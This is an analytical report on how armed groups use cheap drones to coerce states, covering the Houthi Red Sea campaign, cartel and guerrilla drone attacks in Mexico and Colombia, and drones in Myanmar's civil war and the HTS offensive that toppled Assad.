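The United States could easily afford this. The navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 220 missiles in the Red Sea over fifteen months. Even at $3 million each, those missiles would have cost $660 million, less than 0.1 percent of American defence spending over the same period. Supply was a tighter limit than money. About 80 of the missiles were SM-6s, and the manufacturer was building only about 125 of those a year. American jets later began shooting down drones with guided rockets that cost around $30,000 each, which cuts the ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost to 1.5.

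Whether a $2.1 million missile is worth firing depends on the damage the drone would have done. If a ship and its cargo are worth $200 million, the shot pays for itself if the drone had just over a 1 percent chance of destroying both. But one aerial drone rarely sinks a large ship. If a hit would have done $5 million of damage, the shot pays for itself only if the drone had at least a 42 percent chance of hitting. The missile is clearly worth firing to protect a destroyer worth about $2 billion with some 300 people aboard. The cost ratio also omits what the attacker loses when the defender strikes back, and at Ras Isa the attacker lost far more than the price of a few drones.

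### What each target gave up

| Target | Demand | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | End the war in Gaza and let in aid | No concession clearly due to the Houthis |
| United States | Stop bombing Yemen | Granted in May 2025, in return for the safety of American ships |
| Saudi Arabia and its Yemeni allies, 2024 | Drop measures against banks in Sanaa | Granted after threats |
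| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | End the airstrikes and the blockade | Refused so far, with heavier airstrikes |
| Container lines | Stop serving Israel | Most left the Red Sea, but many still served Israel's Mediterranean ports |
| Tanker owners | Stop carrying Saudi oil through the strait | Some complied |

Israel conceded the least, although it had the most at stake. The port of Eilat, its only outlet on the Red Sea, lost nearly all its traffic, but Israel could import through the Mediterranean. Its two ceasefires with Hamas resulted mainly from bargaining over hostages and from American pressure, to which the Houthis may have added a little.

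The Houthis' easiest success came from a threat alone. In 2024 the central bank of Yemen's recognised government, which Saudi Arabia supports, tried to cut banks in Sanaa off from the financial system. In July the Houthi leader, Abdulmalik al-Houthi, threatened Saudi banks, airports and ports. Later that month the United Nations announced that the measures would end and that Sanaa would get more flights. Saudi Arabia had reportedly pressed its Yemeni allies to give way. The threat was credible because Houthi missiles and drones had hit Saudi oil sites before the 2022 truce. The demand was also small, and most of the embarrassment fell on the recognised government in Aden.

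The Houthis' 2026 demands are much larger. Lifting the blockade and sharing oil revenue would strengthen a hostile government on Saudi Arabia's border, and Riyadh would be conceding in public during a war. Riyadh insists on a UN-backed political settlement, according to The Levant Files' *Houthis Reveal Seven-Point Peace Proposal to Saudi Arabia Through Oman* (2026).

Commercial pressure has hurt Saudi Arabia. The shipowner Heidmar told Saul that it was avoiding Saudi ports. But the biggest known interruption to the country's Red Sea exports came in September, when it shut its pipeline after drone attacks that it said came from Iraq. If Saudi Arabia makes concessions, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the Houthis and how much to Iran and its other allies.

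### A large group beside a narrow strait

United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that the Houthis had about 350,000 fighters. The Houthis tax a population of roughly 20 million or more and collect customs duties at Hodeidah. Estimates put their revenue at well over $1 billion a year. The experts also heard claims that shipping firms were paying the Houthis about $180 million a month for safe passage, but could not verify them.

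Few of those fighters attack ships. The Houthis made a hundred attacks over about fourteen months, or about seven a month, and a few hundred people with enough weapons could probably launch that many. The campaign survived because the larger organisation held the coast, hid launchers in the mountains, replaced dead commanders and kept governing while American, British, Israeli and Saudi aircraft bombed it. A group of a few hundred would have had trouble surviving more than 1,000 American strikes.

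Iranian support is the other large part of the scale the Houthis needed to coerce states. Iran has supplied missiles, components and training, and The Maritime Executive reports that its Revolutionary Guards still have advisers in Yemen. The Houthis assemble many of their own drones but depend on foreign parts. AsiaOne reports that several members told the Associated Press that drone stocks were running low after the Gaza campaign and that the Iran war had disrupted supplies. The group made its biggest gains of 2026 soon afterwards, mostly with ground troops that a smaller group would not have had.

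Around 2010 Somali pirates disrupted shipping without drones, hijacking dozens of ships a year with rifles, ladders and small boats. Insurers raised premiums and some ships took longer routes. The pirates collected ransoms from shipowners but did not change any government's policy. Naval patrols and armed guards largely stopped them within a few years. The Houthis' missiles and drones reach much further and are harder for guards to stop.

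### Missiles, boats and very little AI

The Houthis had sunk four ships by the end of 2025, none of them with aerial drones alone. A ballistic missile hit the Rubymar. An explosive boat blew a hole in the Tutor, and another weapon then struck it. The Magic Seas and the Eternity C sank after attacks involving gunmen, grenades and explosive boats.

There is little public evidence that AI made a difference to the Houthis' drones, anti-ship missiles or explosive boats. The long-range drones mostly fly to pre-set coordinates. A ship moves several kilometres in ten minutes, so a drone needs a sensor, a remote pilot or updated coordinates to hit one. Anti-ship missiles often use a radar or infrared seeker in the last part of their flight, and such seekers predate modern machine learning by decades. People steer the explosive boats by remote control, at least in the attacks with published footage.

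Finding the right ship is also fairly easy. Most merchant ships broadcast their name and position by radio, and commercial databases list their owners. The Houthis still made mistakes, such as hitting the Star Iris in February 2024 while it was carrying corn to Iran, their sponsor. Software that traced ownership more accurately, or found ships that had switched off their transmitters, could make their threats more selective and reduce their need for Iranian intelligence. The Houthis coerced the United States without such software, but it seems a more plausible near-term use of AI for them than drone swarms.

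Iran used similar weapons in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, with the resources of a state of about 90 million people. It effectively closed the strait, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil. This helped push oil above $100 a barrel in September, when Middle Eastern foreign ministers were reportedly discussing a temporary arrangement for shipping, according to MarineLink's *Houthi Forces Reach Perim Island, Raising Red Sea Shipping Threat* (2026). Iran had not ended the war by early December, and an enemy naval blockade was hurting its own trade. War-risk premiums at Hormuz were 6 to 9 percent in September, close to the 7 percent for some Saudi-linked ships near Yemen. Heidmar's chief executive told Saul that Hormuz was the easier of the two routes at the time, because the US Navy was giving ships some cover there and no one was doing so in the Red Sea.

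## Armed drones of criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia

Criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia have no sponsor comparable to Iran, which supplied the Houthis with missiles, parts and training. They buy commercial drones, often online, and fit them with homemade bombs, so their record is better evidence of what cheap hardware can do by itself. Drones have helped them drive people out of villages, fight rivals and harass police and soldiers. So far, neither national government is known to have made a concession because of the drones.

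Most of these groups are large. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG), the heaviest known user of armed drones in Mexico, has thousands of members. The National Liberation Army (ELN), a Colombian guerrilla force that also profits from drugs and extortion, has about 6,000.

### Counting bombs and counting attacks

The most quoted Mexican figures are the defence ministry's counts of improvised bombs for drones: 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in 2023 up to 21 August. The ministry's slides in Gobierno de México's *Informe de Seguridad* (2023) show that the counts include bombs that the authorities found or destroyed, as well as bombs that went off. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* and El Economista (2023) both call them drone attacks, and *Illicit Innovation* gives the last figure as covering the first half of 2023.

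*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counts 221 attacks, 27 of them deadly, with 77 people killed. The researchers work with NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, and used public information, including data from the conflict monitor ACLED. Mexico had well over 100,000 murders in the same period.

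From 2021 to August 2023 the ministry counted 600 bombs, nearly three times the number of attacks NCITE counted over a period almost twice as long. One attack can use several bombs, and a raid on a workshop can turn up dozens that were never dropped. NCITE can count only reported attacks, and people in cartel territory often don't report them. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) noted that residents of parts of the western state of Michoacán described near-daily attacks. Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* gives only 35 attacks for what appears to be the whole of 2023, and 77 for the next year.

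A few days of attacks can also distort the annual totals. Small Wars Journal's summary of the NCITE report (2026) attributes 20 attacks in 2024 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana, another cartel, and 15 of them took place within 72 hours in March. NCITE attributes 42 of the 221 attacks to the CJNG, but it could not link 136 of the 221 to any particular group.

The recent trend in drone attacks in Mexico is unclear. ACLED recorded at least 54 drone strikes by armed groups there from January to late August 2026, about the same pace as in 2025. In October the defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, said attacks had fallen but gave no figures, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones*. The headline of Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) put the number of attacks at more than a thousand.

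### Colombia's steeper rise

Colombia now has more drone attacks than any other country in the region, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026). Here too, the totals depend on what people count.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican defence ministry | Drone bombs found, destroyed or detonated | 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, 260 in 2023 to 21 August |
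| NCITE | Publicly reported attacks in Mexico | 221 in 2021–2025 |
| Colombian defence ministry | "Effective" attacks on security forces | 61 in 2024, 333 in 2025 |
| ACLED | Publicly reported attacks in Colombia | 1 in 2023, 38 in 2024, 149 in 2025 |

The ministry's figures are in *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), and ACLED's are in The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The ministry also reported 119 incidents for 2024, which probably include attacks it did not consider effective. Diálogo's *Drones* cites Colombian authorities as reporting more than 8,000 attacks in 2025. If that total includes every attempt, about one in 24 was effective.

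Casualty figures are less reliable. UNMAS says there are no official statistics on civilians killed or injured by armed drones. It attributes to drones a rise in military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025, but these totals must include other causes, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023. Garrison's personal newsletter, *Drone Warfare*, puts casualties among the security forces at more than 480 by March 2026. CSIS cites ACLED data showing at least 11 deaths in the first five months of 2025.

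The ministry breaks down the attacks by department (similar to a province), which gives only a rough idea of who was responsible. About 63 percent of the 2025 attacks took place in Nariño, Cauca and Valle del Cauca, in the south-west, where the strongest groups are mostly dissidents of the FARC, the guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. Another 7 percent were in and around Catatumbo, near Venezuela, where the ELN is strong. This suggests that FARC dissidents carried out most of the attacks on security forces. CSIS named the ELN as the main perpetrator in early 2025, but it counted attacks on all targets, and the ELN had just begun a major offensive in Catatumbo.

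Criminal groups in both countries have killed members of the security forces with drones. Garrison reports that the ELN killed a Colombian soldier with a drone on 3 March 2025, the first such death in Colombia. In April 2026 a drone killed three soldiers near the border with Ecuador. Diálogo reports that the authorities blamed the Comandos de la Frontera, a trafficking group that includes former FARC members.

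### What the groups want from drones

Mexican cartels mostly use armed drones against civilians, village defence forces and each other, according to NCITE. Attacks on police and soldiers are less common but seem to be increasing. Defence ministry records list 16 attacks on army personnel in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Mexico Logs 16 Armed-Drone Strikes on Army Across Five States*.

The drones' largest effect has been to drive people from their homes. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* describes the CJNG bombing rural Michoacán to make it uninhabitable. A rival alliance, Carteles Unidos, had support in the villages, and the CJNG drove out tens of thousands of people instead of trying to win them over. Mexico News Daily's *Drone drops explosives on civilians' camp in Michoacán* reports that a drone believed to belong to the CJNG dropped four explosives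 on a camp of displaced villagers and filmed them running.

The political scientist Håvard Haugstvedt studied 44 such incidents from 2017 to 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) summarises his finding that cartels attack civilians and private property far more often than the Islamic State or the Houthis do. Haugstvedt thinks cartels do this to show whole towns who is in charge, and that videos of the attacks matter almost as much as the bombs. These attacks coerce farmers rather than the state.

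In Colombia the groups attack the state more often, though UNMAS doubts that they are trying to defeat it and thinks they want to control their routes for drug trafficking and illegal mining. They therefore attack police stations in towns and army units in the countryside. In June 2025 FARC dissidents circulated notices in Cauca and Valle del Cauca warning residents to stay away from police stations and bases that drones were about to attack. Through the notices, the dissidents told the public that police stations were dangerous to live near and that their quarrel was with the state.

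Local officials in both countries are exposed to drone attacks. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2018 a police commander in Tecate, on the US border, found a drone on his patio carrying two grenades and a note telling him to back off. The threat was precise and inexpensive. In October 2025 the CJNG flew a drone with a homemade bomb into the state prosecutor's heavily protected compound in Tijuana. Nobody died, but according to Brookings, the attack showed that the cartel could reach places officials had considered safe.

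### El Caracol, Guerrero, 2023

From May 2023, attackers repeatedly hit Nuevo Poblado El Caracol, a mountain village in the southern Mexican state of Guerrero, with homemade bombs dropped from drones and with high-calibre guns. Local media linked the attacks to a territorial dispute between two criminal groups, La Familia Michoacana and Los Tlacos. El Economista counted at least six attacks by late August, which had killed two men and forced some 600 people out of the village for several days.

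The government had moved the community to the village in the 1980s. The village was unusually vulnerable because most of the houses had sheet-metal roofs that a small bomb could go through. Those who stayed crowded into the few concrete rooms. On 26 August drones and gunmen attacked again around midday, killing one of the two men. Food and medicine were running out by then, and a priest who ran a human rights centre was organising an aid convoy.

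Hundreds of people left their homes after a handful of attacks, so drones backed by gunmen were effective at coercing a village. The cartels made no known demand of the federal government. On 1 August, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had sent Congress a bill to punish drone attacks more severely, with prison terms of up to 53 years.

### El Plateado, Cauca, 2024–2025

El Plateado is a town in a coca-growing canyon in south-western Colombia that FARC dissidents had controlled for years. The government suspended its ceasefire with them in March 2024, and UNMAS thinks this probably contributed to the rise in drone attacks. In July a drone dropped a grenade on a football game in the town, killing a 10-year-old boy and injuring twelve others. His was the first known death from a drone attack in Colombia.

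In October 2024 the government sent about 1,400 soldiers and police to retake the town. The troops got in, but drones made it dangerous for them to stay. "Every day they try and attack," the army's commander in Cauca said, according to NBC News' *Growing use of deadly drones by Colombian militants terrifies residents*. A year after the operation began, another drone attack in the area injured eight schoolchildren and four other civilians.

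The dissidents also had ways to put pressure on the troops without drones. Soldiers are less free to shoot at villagers than at a drone, and in March 2025 a crowd that officials said the dissidents had organised seized 29 police officers and soldiers in the area and held them for two days.

Drones could become more useful for denial if they threatened helicopters, which Colombian forces need to reach places without good roads. On 21 August 2025, thirteen police officers died when their helicopter came down during an anti-drug operation. Garrison writes that FARC dissidents used drones to bring it down, but UNMAS leaves open whether the cause was a drone or explosives buried where the helicopter landed.

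The timing of government concessions in Colombia doesn't suggest that armed groups won them with drones. The government agreed ceasefires with the ELN and the main FARC dissident force in 2023, when the ministry recorded no drone attacks. By 2025, when it recorded 333 effective attacks, the government had suspended talks with the ELN and was fighting most of the dissidents. Drone attacks may have increased because the ceasefires ended, so the timing doesn't show that the attacks caused the talks to fail either.

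### Lessons from Ukraine, and how little autonomy

CSIS notes that the CJNG had a "Drone Operators" unit with its own insignia. For years its main method was to hover a quadcopter over a target and drop a bomb, much as the Islamic State did at Mosul. The cartel fitted release mechanisms to larger commercial drones, and in 2023 authorities found a machine shop that made bomb casings, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed by cartel*.

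The newer methods resemble those used in Ukraine. In April 2025 a video appeared to show a cartel using an FPV drone for the first time, though the drone failed its mission. NCITE reports that the CJNG has also experimented with fibre-optic control. In August 2026 Colombian media reported the country's first documented attack by a criminal group with drones that explode on impact. ZN.UA adds that police found spools of fibre-optic cable and 3D-printed parts. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya) cites experts who say that no such "kamikaze" attacks had been reported in the region, which conflicts with these accounts and with the Tijuana attack.

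UNMAS cites reports that members of Mexican and Colombian criminal groups joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training, and Ynetnews' *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* makes a similar claim. But much of the groups' drone skill is local. FARC dissidents recruited explosives experts from the old guerrilla war, and InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime, says Mexican groups have hired former Colombian soldiers to help arm drones.

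The groups' drones show little sign of autonomy beyond the stabilisation and satellite positioning of ordinary commercial drones. UNMAS describes the Colombian drones as mainly remote-operated, with a range of 4 to 8 kilometres and a payload of up to 5 kilograms. The pilot releases the bomb with a click, and an overloaded drone sometimes drops it by accident. Groups hire technicians to modify drones and remove the manufacturers' software restrictions, which takes skill but doesn't make a drone autonomous. Reports of "swarm" attacks in Catatumbo seem to describe several drones flying together, and there is no evidence that software coordinated them.

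Brookings expects AI navigation and automated weapons to reduce the number of gunmen and lookouts cartels need, but this is a forecast. When jamming becomes a problem, criminal groups may well turn first to controlling drones by fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI. The Colombian army's locally made attack drone, the Dragom, already has an autonomous mode, which is more autonomy than the groups are known to use.

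### Governments spend more and concede nothing

Drones have changed national policy in both countries, but the changes have not favoured the attackers. Colombia announced an "Anti-Drone Shield" estimated to cost $1.69 billion and tightened restrictions on importing drones. Its army created a drone battalion of nearly 250 specialists that also has jamming equipment. After Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026, his government arranged to borrow three Reaper drones from the United States for surveillance and possible strikes, according to Amaya.

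The shield's cost works out at about $5 million for each effective attack in 2025. That overstates the burden, because the equipment should last for years and would also protect against future attacks. But the government couldn't spend the money on other things, and delivery could be slow. NPR (2025) reported that Colombia was making just eight of its latest military drones a month, while traffickers could order dozens online without any permits. Jammers can also cut off the phones of the people they are supposed to protect.

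Some of Mexico's counter-drone defences are far from the worst attacks. Trevilla said in late August 2026 that the armed forces had deployed 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border. Drones cross the border mainly for smuggling and surveillance, and NCITE found that most attacks took place in central Mexico, especially in Michoacán and Guerrero. However, the US government most wants action at the border. In August, US forces used a laser to shoot down three smugglers' drones near Texas, according to El Financiero's *¿Qué sabemos de los drones derribados por Estados Unidos en la frontera* (2026). A new agreement lets Mexico buy drones and counter-drone equipment through the US Army's online marketplace.

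Cartels also defend themselves against drones. A member of one Sinaloa Cartel faction posed for a photograph with a jammer that sells for about $100,000. Criminal groups may use drones partly in response to pressure from the state, because a pilot several kilometres away is harder to catch than a gunman at a roadblock. A rise in drone attacks could therefore mean a group is avoiding open fights it expects to lose.

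### What gunmen and bribes could already get

The biggest concession that Latin American criminals have extracted by violence came long before they had drones. In the 1980s Colombian drug traffickers, led by Pablo Escobar, began a campaign of assassinations, bombings and kidnappings to stop the government from extraditing them to the United States. In June 1991 the assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians, and Escobar surrendered the same day. Bribery probably helped, and many Colombians opposed extradition anyway. Congress lifted the ban in 1997.

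Bribery remains more useful than drones for many purposes. A police chief paid by a cartel can warn it of raids and let shipments through, while one who is only frightened may do neither. Bribes also spare officials the embarrassment of yielding in public. By mid-June 2026, one Mexican operation against collusion had led to the arrest of 85 current and former officials.

Assassination also takes few resources, but it can backfire. In November 2025 a gunman killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in Michoacán, at a public celebration. The federal government responded with a new security plan and more than 12,000 personnel in the state. The shooting changed federal policy in Michoacán more than years of drone attacks on its villages had, but in a way that a cartel is unlikely to have wanted.

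The clearest recent case of a cartel coercing the Mexican government was in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, on 17 October 2019. Soldiers had detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. The United States wanted Ovidio extradited. Within hours, hundreds of gunmen had blocked roads, burned vehicles, taken soldiers hostage and attacked a housing complex where military families lived. The government released Ovidio, and President López Obrador said he had approved the decision to save lives.

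The cartel met the requirements for coercion without a drone campaign. It demanded the release of one man, which the government could grant immediately. The threat to the city was obvious, and the gunmen had a good reason to go home once they got him back. The cartel also needed an organisation that could put hundreds of armed men on the streets in an afternoon, which a few drone pilots could not have replaced.

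The concession lasted a little over three years. In January 2023 the army returned with more troops, captured Guzmán and flew him to Mexico City. Gunmen fired on aircraft at Culiacán's airport during the operation, and 29 people died. Mexico extradited Guzmán that September. Drones that could reliably hit parked aircraft might make a similar operation harder.

The CJNG's drones did not prevent Mexican forces from killing its leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, on 22 February 2026. The forces used American intelligence to raid a ranch at Tapalpa, in Jalisco. Because Oseguera was dead, the cartel could not offer to stop fighting in exchange for his release, as the gunmen in Culiacán could for a living prisoner. The government sent 2,000 more troops to Jalisco and in April arrested two other senior figures. By late August the cartel had not visibly split. Violence in Jalisco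 was 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, possibly because the cartel was avoiding attention in its home state. It continued to fight rivals elsewhere and blocked roads in Michoacán in August.

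## Drones in the insurgencies of Myanmar, Syria and the Sahel

Criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia mostly want the state to leave their business alone. Insurgents want territory or control of the government, and they use drones much as an army would, to help infantry take bases. This is brute force rather than coercion, so the wars in Myanmar and Syria are only indirect evidence about the minimum scale needed to coerce a state. They do show how much cheap drones strengthen an organised group and how long the advantage lasts. Mali, where jihadists cut off much of the capital's fuel in 2025, is closer to a case of coercion, though drones had little to do with it.

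Myanmar's resistance is a loose collection of ethnic armies and newer militias fighting the generals who took power in a February 2021 coup. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. JNIM is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and fights the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. The fighter numbers are rough estimates.

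| | Myanmar's resistance | HTS | JNIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | Tens of thousands, in hundreds of groups | 10,000–30,000 | About 6,000 |
| Money | Mining, taxes, trade, donations from abroad | Taxes and customs in the region it governed | Ransoms, taxes, gold, cattle |
| Outside help | No open state sponsor; drones and ammunition from across the Chinese border | Turkish-backed allies; some reported Ukrainian help | No known state sponsor |
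| Drones | Agricultural and camera drones that drop bombs; home-built one-way drones | Home-built one-way drones; small bombers; FPV drones | Camera drones that drop bombs; some FPV drones |
| Autonomy | Little beyond remote control and pre-set routes | The same | The same |
| Demands | An end to military rule; self-rule for ethnic minorities | At first an end to the shelling of its territory, then Assad's removal | An end to limits on rural fuel sales; ultimately Islamic rule |
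| Outcome | Large gains by 2024, partly reversed since | Took Damascus | Fuel crisis in the capital; no announced concession by the end of 2025 |

### Myanmar's resistance builds an air force

The militias that formed after Myanmar's coup had few rifles and little ammunition. They could ambush convoys with homemade mines but could do little against a fortified base. Within months they turned to Chinese agricultural drones, which people there already knew how to fly and which could carry mortar rounds (Arnold 2026, *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*). Young people who had fled the cities learned from online videos how to modify smaller drones with 3D-printed parts. A 27-year-old IT engineer leads a unit of about 60 people near the Thai border, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). The unit's one-way drones can cost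 as little as a few hundred dollars.

ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 "drone strike events" by resistance groups after that. This count understates the number of strikes, because ACLED treats all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and classifies strikes during a firefight as battles. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reproduces a broader ACLED total of 4,704 events of all kinds involving drones in Myanmar by October 2025.

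The drones mattered most in Operation 1027, which began on 27 October 2023. Three ethnic armies known as the Brotherhood Alliance attacked army bases across northern Shan State, near China. They had been buying drones in bulk for months, and Arnold thinks they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the operation. The bombs killed defenders and broke up counterattacks until infantry could surround and storm a base. Within a few weeks the alliance had overrun about 180 bases, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. Other groups then launched their own offensives, and by the end of 2024 the resistance held over 40 percent of the country.

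The alliance had other advantages. Its three armies were among the most experienced in the country, and they captured artillery as they advanced. The army they faced had been fighting on many fronts for more than two years. China could have stopped the offensive but chose not to, which the BBC attributes to Chinese frustration with online-scam centres run by clans allied to the generals.

Attacks far behind the front achieved less. In November 2024 resistance groups sent 24 drones against two military bases at Meiktila, in central Myanmar, and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. The groups spent nearly a year planning the attack and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the operation. Other drones reached the capital, Naypyidaw, and one attack reportedly wounded the army's second-in-command. Arnold judges that such attacks were never frequent enough to ground the army's jets.

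### The army catches up

Myanmar's generals had jets and helicopters, so for years they saw little use for cheap drones, until Operation 1027 changed their minds. In November 2023 the junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, toured Chinese drone makers and reportedly ordered thousands of parts. The army bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones in mid-2024, and that July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare with Chinese and Russian support.

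The army also installed better jammers at almost all its major bases. ACLED describes models that block four frequency channels at up to 1,000 metres, while most resistance drones can use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. Ukrainian-style guidance modules would help, but there is little sign that Myanmar's resistance has obtained them. Arnold found that the resistance had not adopted fibre-optic drones either, even in 2025, but BNI's *Junta launches suicide drone attacks on villages in Mawkmai* reports that soldiers and an allied militia are using Chinese-made FPV drones with fibre-optic cables.

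The resistance also had trouble getting drones. In late 2024 China restricted exports of drones and their parts to Myanmar at the army's request. The price of an agricultural drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. ACLED analyst Su Mon Thant told DW that while a resistance group was trying to get two drones in three months, the army could order a thousand at once.

In January 2024 ACLED recorded over 130 drone strike events by the resistance in Myanmar and five or six by the army. In February 2025 the army's total exceeded the resistance's for the first time, with nearly 50 against fewer than 40. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* gives a separate count of 40 by the army and 12 by the newer militias as of 25 February 2026.

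The army then began to retake towns. The resistance had captured Kyaukme, on the main road to China, after months of fighting in 2024, and the army took it back in three weeks in October 2025. By July 2026 the army had recaptured about 27 towns, according to ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026), and its opponents were returning to guerrilla warfare.

Drones were only part of this recovery. The army conscripted more than 60,000 people from 2024 onwards, and it carried out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024. *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare* (Sterman, 2026) cites figures from the resistance's National Unity Government that count more than 7,500 conventional airstrikes by the army since the start of 2025, along with 1,459 drone strikes and over 1,600 attacks by light manned aircraft such as motorised paragliders. Drones made up about 14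 percent of these attacks. The share understates their importance, because scouting drones also find targets for jets and artillery. But the army has attacked with light manned aircraft slightly more often than with drones, which suggests it mainly wanted cheap bombing, whether or not the aircraft had a pilot on board.

China contributed at least as much to the insurgents' setbacks as the drones did. In April 2025, under Chinese pressure, one of the three Brotherhood armies gave up Lashio, the largest town it had captured. The most powerful armed group on the border also agreed to stop supplying ammunition to the others. The BBC reports that China achieved this just by closing border gates and detaining a few leaders. This is probably the clearest example of coercion in the war, and a great power carried it out against insurgents.

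### Does an equalising weapon stay equalising?

For about three years, cheap drones in Myanmar were the equaliser they are often said to be, helping the weaker side most because anyone could buy them. The army was slow to see their value, but it overtook the resistance in drone strikes sixteen months after Operation 1027 because it had a bigger budget and better suppliers. Once both sides had drones, the price of each one mattered less than how many each side could buy and whether they could fly through jamming.

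The resistance has kept much of what it won, though. ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) found that at the end of 2025 resistance forces still held 87 towns, and the army had retaken only 26 of the bases it had lost, leaving at least 150 outside its control. The New York Times' *Myanmar's Civil War Started With a Coup 5 Years Ago* (2026) put more than half the country under rebel militias in June 2026. This differs from ISP-Myanmar's 38 percent estimate probably because the two sources define control differently.

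The army's progress also slowed in late 2026. On 4 September it launched Operation 4926 against the Arakan Army, the Brotherhood group that holds nearly all of Rakhine State in the west. Within weeks, DVB's *Airstrikes hit four towns in Rakhine State as military 'Operation 4926' falters* (2026) described the offensive as faltering, though the outlet is sympathetic to the resistance. In November, Kachin forces seized an outpost in northern Shan State and cut an army supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

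Resistance drones still work against some targets. The army has lost many roads, so it supplies isolated garrisons with helicopters that have to land in predictable places. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) finds repeated drone attacks on landing sites in three regions since 2024, though it has low confidence in each individual claim of damage. The army turned to FPV drones near the Thai border in November after heavy infantry losses. *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (Karen News, 2026) adds that the army's shells had been landing in Thailand, which drew warnings from Bangkok.

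A temporary lead in drones produced fairly lasting gains because infantry occupied the ground while the lead lasted. A group that only wanted to coerce the generals would have done worse, because strikes became harder to keep up once the army had jammers and China had cut off supplies.

Myanmar's generals have made no known political concession to the resistance. They announced a 100-day peace plan in April 2026, but told the newer militias to surrender and refused to recognise the National Unity Government. When the plan expired on 31 July, Min Aung Hlaing said 13 ethnic armed groups had joined the talks, but according to ACLED, none of them was fighting the army.

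### The offensive that toppled Assad

HTS had governed most of Idlib, in north-western Syria, for years and had used a long lull in the war to professionalise its forces. Its drone unit, the Shaheen ("Falcon") Brigades, had a substantial budget and built its own drones. Lawfare reports that an engineer answering directly to the group's leader, Abu Mohammed al-Jolani, was believed to run the unit. Operators trained on flight-simulator games, according to GNET (2024).

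The deadliest drone attack linked to HTS came a year before the offensive. In October 2023 drones carrying explosives hit a military academy in Homs, killing more than 100 people and injuring 125. Nobody claimed the attack, and it came with no known demand. Assad's government responded by bombarding Idlib.

On 27 November 2024 HTS and its allies attacked west of Aleppo. According to Syria Weekly's *SPECIAL* (2024), they first fired at least three locally made cruise missiles at front-line positions. Groups of one-way drones then struck army posts, lookouts and places where tanks were hidden. Syria Revisited's *Deterrence of Aggression* describes infantry advancing behind this bombardment in armoured carriers, some of them homemade, supported by tanks. Mortar and anti-tank crews followed and set up on the captured ground. Drones also scouted ahead of the attacks on Aleppo and Hama and hit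 high-value targets. The rebels held most of Aleppo within three days, and Assad fled the country on 8 December.

The drones probably helped HTS quickly break the front line west of Aleppo, which may have started the panic that followed. Lawfare calls their role pivotal. GNET attributes the advance mainly to HTS's professionalisation and the regime's weakness, and the course of the campaign supports this view. Assad's conscripts were poorly paid, and many abandoned their posts. A week into the offensive he ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, too late to make a difference. The first rebels to enter Damascus came from southern Syria and had no drone force comparable to HTS's.

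Assad's foreign allies had rescued him before, but by this time Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, which did not join the defence of Aleppo, and Russia had committed most of its effort to Ukraine. Russian jets still bombed the rebels, and militias from Iraq came to help Assad, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Rebels Seize Aleppo, Renewing Fighting in Decade-Long Syrian Conflict*. New Lines' *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo* notes that earlier rebel forces with more fighters and resources had never taken the whole city.

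Ukraine also sent HTS 150 FPV drones and about 20 operators in Idlib several weeks before the offensive, according to a Washington Post account summarised in Responsible Statecraft's *How Ukraine is helping the HTS militants who overthrew Assad*. Western intelligence sources cited by The Media Line thought this help played only a minor role. In 2025, Ukraine built 150 FPV drones about every 18 minutes.

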